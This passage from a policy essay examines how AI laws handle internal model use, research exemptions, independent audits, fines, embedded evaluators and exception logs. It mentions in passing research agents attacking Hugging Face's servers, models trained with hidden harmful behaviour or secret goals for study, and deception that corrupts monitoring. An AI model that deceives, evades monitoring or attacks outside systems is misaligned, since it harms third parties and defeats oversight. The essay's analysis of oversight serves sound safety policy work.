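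| The six weeks | If the Act applies, the company keeps assessing risks | Summary of any internal risk assessment on the next reporting date | The same, to a different office |
| Release | The Act clearly applies, and the company sends in its detailed report | Public report on the model, no later than release | The same |

Article 2(6) would not exempt this company, because it always meant to sell the model, so research was never the sole purpose, and code for its next model is product-oriented. If Pistillo is right about "own use", Article 2(8) would exempt the company only until it began using the model internally. If he is wrong, the Act's duties might not clearly begin until the model went on sale, and by then the model could already have done its most consequential work inside the company.

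In the American states, the summaries are due every three months, or about every thirteen weeks. If the six weeks of internal use are equally likely to start at any point in that period, the chance that a reporting date falls during that use is 6 in 13, or about 46%. The state is therefore slightly more likely than not to receive its summary after the public already has the model. If the company started using the model the day after sending a summary, the next one would be due about seven weeks after release.

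Maheshwari and colleagues recommend that whenever developers start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they write a risk report arguing that this is safe. That would solve the timing problem if developers sent the report to the state immediately, though they would still have to decide when a model was substantially more capable.

If the company never released the model, the American states would not require a public report, and the EU would receive the detailed report only if internal use counted as placing the model on the market. California and New York would still receive the quarterly summaries, so they would probably know more about the model than the EU would, even though the EU's law is much broader in other respects.

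### The case for exempting research

Legislators have good reason to exempt research, because safety researchers often deliberately create what a product law is meant to prevent. Pistillo describes studies in which researchers trained hidden harmful behaviour into models to see whether safety training would remove it, or gave a model a secret objective and asked auditors to find it. A rule requiring every model to be safe before anyone used it would make such experiments pointless or illegal.

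The paperwork would also burden universities more than companies. A doctoral student might train forty small models in a term and throw away all but one. If each needed a two-day assessment, she would spend eighty working days on forms, which is longer than the term. The company in the example has a compliance department and only one model to assess.

The American laws don't cover the professor, mainly because her models are far below the states' computing threshold. New York also exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state. This exemption covers a professor whatever her model can do, but not a company's laboratory running the same experiment. The EU's exemption depends on purpose, so both could qualify, but the professor might lose it by publishing her model for others to test. Pistillo cites legal scholars who argue that a model released to the public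 no longer has research as its sole purpose.

Lawmakers could keep these protections and still cover the company's six weeks. Kwon and Casper suggest basing duties on what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or whether it runs with reduced safeguards. The company's models would meet the first two conditions and the doctoral student's rarely would, but regulators would depend on the company to report whether its models meet them.

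A limit on computing power is easier to check. Suppose a law exempted research until a model had used 100,000 chip-hours. A study using 50 chips for a week would use 8,400 and remain exempt. A company running its research agents on 5,000 chips would reach the limit in 20 hours. Kwon and Casper warn that such limits may not track risk very well. A small hacking test could reach someone else's servers while staying under this limit, and a large safety test could exceed it without endangering anybody.

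REACH's approach could help with the hacking test, because its research exemption limits the conditions of the research as well as the quantity of the chemical. For AI, controlled conditions could mean that the model can't reach outside machines, only a few named people can use it, and the laboratory keeps full records. A university studying deception on an isolated computer would remain exempt. OpenAI's July tests would have lost the exemption as soon as the agents reached the internet, although OpenAI would have needed to detect this to know that the exemption no longer applied.

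## What would make a rule bind the developer that wrote it

Even when a law covers internal use, a developer can avoid being bound by its rule in several ways. It can rewrite the rule when a product depends on the outcome, hire a lenient assessor, or show the assessor very little. It can also treat the fine as a business expense, point to a rival that ignores the rule, or grant itself an exception that nobody later reviews. Lawmakers have so far addressed only some of these.

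### Fixing the rule before the case arises

A company that decides what a rule means after seeing its model's test results already knows which meaning will let it release the model. xAI had a coding model to release when it said that its limit on lying did not cover coding models.

Scientists reduce this temptation by pre-registering a study. Before they have any data, they write down the question, the measure and the result that would count as success. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. They also warn that once a measure becomes a target, companies may improve their score without becoming safer. An auditor can limit this by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions private, and the company should promise not to look at the questions or train on them.

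The American state laws let a developer change its framework and explain why afterwards, so the rule isn't fixed in advance. A stricter law could apply each change only to models whose training starts after the change. If a model failed to meet the company's limit in March and the company relaxed the limit in April, that model would still have to meet the old one. This would sometimes keep a bad rule in force for months, so the law would also need to let an outside assessor approve urgent corrections.

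### Choosing and paying the assessor

The auditors in Gujarat reported far more truthfully when researchers assigned them at random, paid them from a central fund and re-checked their work. No AI law yet requires all three measures.

Illinois has gone further than California or New York. Governor JB Pritzker signed its AI safety law on 7 July 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and from 2028 large frontier developers will need an independent audit every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. But the developer still hires the auditor, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill shortly before it became law. An auditor that writes a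 harsh report in 2028 may therefore lose the 2029 contract.

Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for the most demanding audits. The money could come from an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, business customers or insurers. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a good reason to want an accurate estimate of the risk. The researchers don't recommend any particular model, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

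Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a very thorough audit would cost several million dollars a year. A 0.1% levy on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million, enough to pay for ten audits at $5 million each.

They also recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, that audit firms keep audits separate from consulting, and that people wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it supplies more than 10 or 15% of their fees. That threshold would be hard to copy in AI because a firm that audited only five frontier developers would get an average of 20% of its fees from each. It would need other work or a looser limit.

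### What the assessor can see

An independent audit is of little use if the developer shows the auditor only its safest model. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditor must accept without verifying.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can do | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and read selected documents | Differences between what the documents describe and what staff do | $300,000 to $600,000 |
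| 2. Moderate | Several months | Repeat some of the company's tests, read records of decisions and interview staff | Training runs the company has not disclosed | $1 million or more |
| 3. High | Several years | Examine any system or decision and review safety exceptions as they happen | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Inspect sites at short notice, check the hardware and use several separate teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

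In January 2026 the researchers recommended the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if investment began soon.

The third level is the most important for self-exemption because it is the only one where the auditor sees each exception when the company makes it. At a lower level, an auditor could correctly report that a product is well protected while a research model runs under much looser rules. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness". An audit of ChatGPT's safeguards in early July 2026 might have found nothing wrong, yet most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face that month ran on a prototype that no customer could use. An auditor therefore needs a list of every model the company runs, including versions with safeguards turned off.

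According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, Illinois will require developers to give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developers publish. Developers and auditors may disagree about which materials are necessary. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would benefit from refusing.

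### Making a breach cost more than it earns

A company that cares only about money will keep a rule if the penalty it expects for a breach is larger than the gain:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain*

Suppose a developer would gain $200 million by releasing a model early without a required test, and has a 25% chance of being caught. For the developer to expect to lose money by skipping the test, the penalty must be more than $800 million. If the chance of being caught falls to 10%, the penalty must be more than $2 billion.

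The EU's AI Act caps fines on developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $40 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.2 billion. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois has the same limits as New York, according to Latham & Watkins.

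| Law | Largest fine for one violation | Expected fine at 25% detection | Expected fine at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, assuming $40 billion turnover | $1.2 billion | $300 million | $120 million |
| New York and Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | $750,000 | $300,000 |
| California | $1 million | $250,000 | $100,000 |

The EU's maximum fine would make this breach unprofitable on average if the chance of detection were 25%, but not if it were 10%. The breach becomes worthwhile once the chance falls below one in six, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. The state fines would not deter the company even if it were certain to be caught, because it could pay $3 million and keep $197 million. California could count many violations, but at a 25% chance of detection it would need more than 800 to deter the company.

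A fine based on turnover is weak against a very advanced developer that sells almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence as a developer that does not prioritise selling to businesses, or perhaps releasing anything at all. A laboratory with $100 million in turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million in the EU, however dangerous its model was.

Better detection may be cheaper than larger fines. With a $1.2 billion fine, raising the chance of detection from 10% to 25% increases the expected penalty by $180 million. An audit costing several million dollars a year would be well worth the money if it achieved half of that increase.

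Regulators can also penalise a company by delaying a release. If a new model would earn $100 million a week, a nine-week delay would cost the company $900 million in revenue. Dario Amodei has proposed a federal agency that could block a release from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Rubio-Licht argues that a laboratory that fails a safety evaluation should have to fix the model or withhold it, since otherwise the evaluation is only a gesture of good faith. But blocking a release doesn't affect a model that the company never meant to sell, so the regulator would also need the power to stop internal use.

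Penalties do less to deter a company that sincerely believes it is following the rule, though they may lead it to pay for a second opinion.

### Binding rivals at the same time

Suppose developers A and B each decide whether to keep a costly safety rule. The invented scores below combine profit and safety, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the rule | B breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 8 |
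| **A breaks the rule** | A 8, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, both do best if both keep a safety rule. If B keeps it, A gets 10 points by keeping it and 8 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 2 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it, so A wants to do whatever B does. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B will keep the rule, A can expect 6 points from keeping it and 6.5 from breaking it. A will keep the rule only if it is more than 60% sure that B will. So two developers who would both prefer to keep the rule may both break it because neither trusts the other enough.

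Verification can change this without changing anyone's values. If an evaluator inside B's offices makes A 90% sure that B is keeping the rule, A can expect 9.2 points from keeping the rule itself and 7.7 from breaking it. Accepting evaluators is also easier when a rival has gone first. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to accept embedded evaluators.

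However, verification can also show developer A that developer B is breaking the rule, and then A will break it too. Verification also wouldn't be enough if breaking the rule alone earned 12 points instead of 8, because A would then break it even if it were certain that B was keeping it. An expected penalty of 4 points would solve both problems. Breaking the rule alone would then earn 8 points, less than the 10 A gets when both keep it. If B broke the rule, A would get 1 point for breaking it too and 2 for keeping it. The developers therefore need both inspection and a penalty, but a voluntary agreement usually provides only inspection.

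A law could bind developers that would never volunteer. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. Elon Musk has suggested that companies test one another's models before release. The group would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Rivals have the expertise and motive to find faults, but they would also have a reason to exaggerate them and a chance to learn trade secrets.

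### Exceptions with an end date

Even a good rule needs exceptions, such as permission to run a hacking test with the classifiers off. But a temporary exception can become permanent if nobody has to renew it.

Anna August, who audits AI systems, describes a small example in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (2026). She found that a university's chatbot for general questions, such as those about the academic calendar, had been opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed it, but nobody officially recorded the incident because no rule required it. August calls this a near miss and says most organisations she audits keep no records of such events.

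August wants governments to require developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed legal deadline, and accept independent audits that cover test environments as well as products. These requirements would give outside reviewers written material to examine without requiring a company to slow down.

An exception log could be a simple list that gives, for each exception, the model, the safeguards that staff had switched off, the reason, who has access, who approved it and when it ends. An outsider would read the log and could refuse a renewal. If Anthropic had limited every internal exemption from its biological-weapons filters to 90 days, the flag that switched off those filters for contractors would have come up for renewal in about August 2025, eight months before the gap closed. Someone would probably have asked then why an internal exemption covered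 so many people outside the company.

An exception should also end early if the conditions that justified it no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar rule for audit certificates, which would lapse if the model, its safeguards or its use changed materially. If OpenAI's permission to test without classifiers had depended on the agents having no internet access, the alert on 27 June would have ended it, and staff would have needed new permission to continue.

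### Who can dismiss the assessor

Anthropic and OpenAI both have embedded evaluators now, on quite different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

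Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, naming METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company looking for signs that models try to undermine human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a non-profit that studies AI behaviour, will spend six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests, which check for behaviour such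 as deception (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). Goodfire will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest others. OpenAI may withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavourable (UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. She told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots".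 OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. He seems right, since a new employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and couldn't read their messages would not know much about the company.

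Both companies chose their own evaluators, and no law requires either company to keep them. The public would probably notice if a company dropped an evaluator after a harsh report, which is some protection.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a more permanent assessor. He wants a standards body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the American securities industry funds and the government's Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Developers would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if models became too dangerous (The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*).

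Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was among those who endorsed the idea. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing such a plan. Hassabis hoped the body would be running by the end of the year, but in September Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still discussing how to create one.

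A developer can stop sending models to a review body as long as membership is voluntary. If membership became compulsory, no single developer could dismiss the body. A review in the last 30 days before release would also come too late to check a model before its internal use, which may have begun months earlier.

California adopted its audit framework in September 2026 and has started by regulating auditors. The sponsor's 2025 draft of Assembly Bill 1405 would have auditors enrol on a public register and let people report their misconduct. A register helps developers find qualified auditors and makes bad ones easier to identify, but it doesn't by itself oblige anyone to commission an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) noted in July that neither California nor New York required one.

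The Illinois auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and whether its internal controls work, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer must publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the report (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*).

| Arrangement | How far it has got | Who chooses the assessor | Who can dismiss it |
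|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR had started by October 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, by not renewing |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Four pilots announced in November 2026 | OpenAI | OpenAI, by not renewing |
| Hassabis's standards body | A proposal under discussion | The body itself would assess | No single developer, if membership is compulsory |
| California's auditor register | The state has an audit framework but had no audit duty in July 2026 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer |
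| Illinois audits | Law signed; audits begin in 2028 | The developer | The developer, by hiring another auditor the next year |

Illinois has the closest thing to a binding rule, because a developer can replace its auditor but can't go without one. A state could improve on this cheaply by assigning auditors from a register like California's and collecting the audit fees itself.

### Secrets and scarce experts

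Developers object that outsiders could leak valuable secrets or publish information that helps other companies build dangerous models faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how difficult it is to protect such information and still let the public check an assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The public learned that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but could check little of the reasoning.

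Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. That is a fair concern, but he also called the information commercially sensitive, and readers can't tell which reason explains a particular redaction.

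The need for secrecy is a better reason not to publish everything than to keep it from an assessor. Companies already show confidential files to financial auditors and possible buyers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices, send the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and confirm that the public summary is fair. They also suggest arbitration for disputes about redactions, which matters most for self-exemption because a company that decides alone what to redact is again judging its own case. METR at least had the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on the missing evidence.

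A shortage of experts is harder to fix quickly. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Apollo had about 15 to 20 staff, so if it has not grown, the six people it is sending to OpenAI are roughly a third of its staff. With so few experts, a law that suddenly required deep audits of every AI company would mostly produce bad audits.

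There are only a few frontier developers. If six each needed ten auditors, that would take 60 people, which seems possible even now. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers to do audits and letting specialists in fields such as biology work under a lead auditor. Many qualified people own shares in AI companies because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would let them help with technical questions if they disclosed the shares, but not lead an audit of a company they partly own.

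### Captured auditors and developers abroad

An auditor can start to see things as its client does, even if someone else pays for the audit. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This allows useful comparisons, but a mistake or leniency by METR would affect the public's view of two leading developers.

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and have a second team repeat an audit. They would give a large share of its board seats to people from outside the AI and auditing industries. The oversight body could also be captured, but a developer would have to win over both the auditor and the people who check the auditor's work.

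The remaining objection is that foreign developers would ignore the rules and overtake those that obey. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before release. Chinese law restricts sending some data abroad, and American export controls limit what can be sent to China, so a foreign auditor might not be able to test Chinese models at all. Brundage and colleagues designed their highest level of assurance partly for agreements between the United States and China, but it does not exist yet.

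Domestic law can still apply to some of these companies. The AI Act covers a Chinese developer that sells its model in Europe, just as it covers an American one. It has much less power over a model that a company in Beijing uses only internally.

How much foreign competition matters depends on how far the rule would set a developer back. A long pause could let a foreign rival take the lead, so a developer has good reason to want that rival bound first. Keeping a log of exceptions, monitoring tests and letting an outsider read the records would set it back far less. OpenAI's new monitoring needs extra computing power, which is a real disadvantage but a much smaller one than stopping. A developer that refuses even these measures because of China would have to explain how keeping a record of the safeguards it has switched off could let a rival overtake it.
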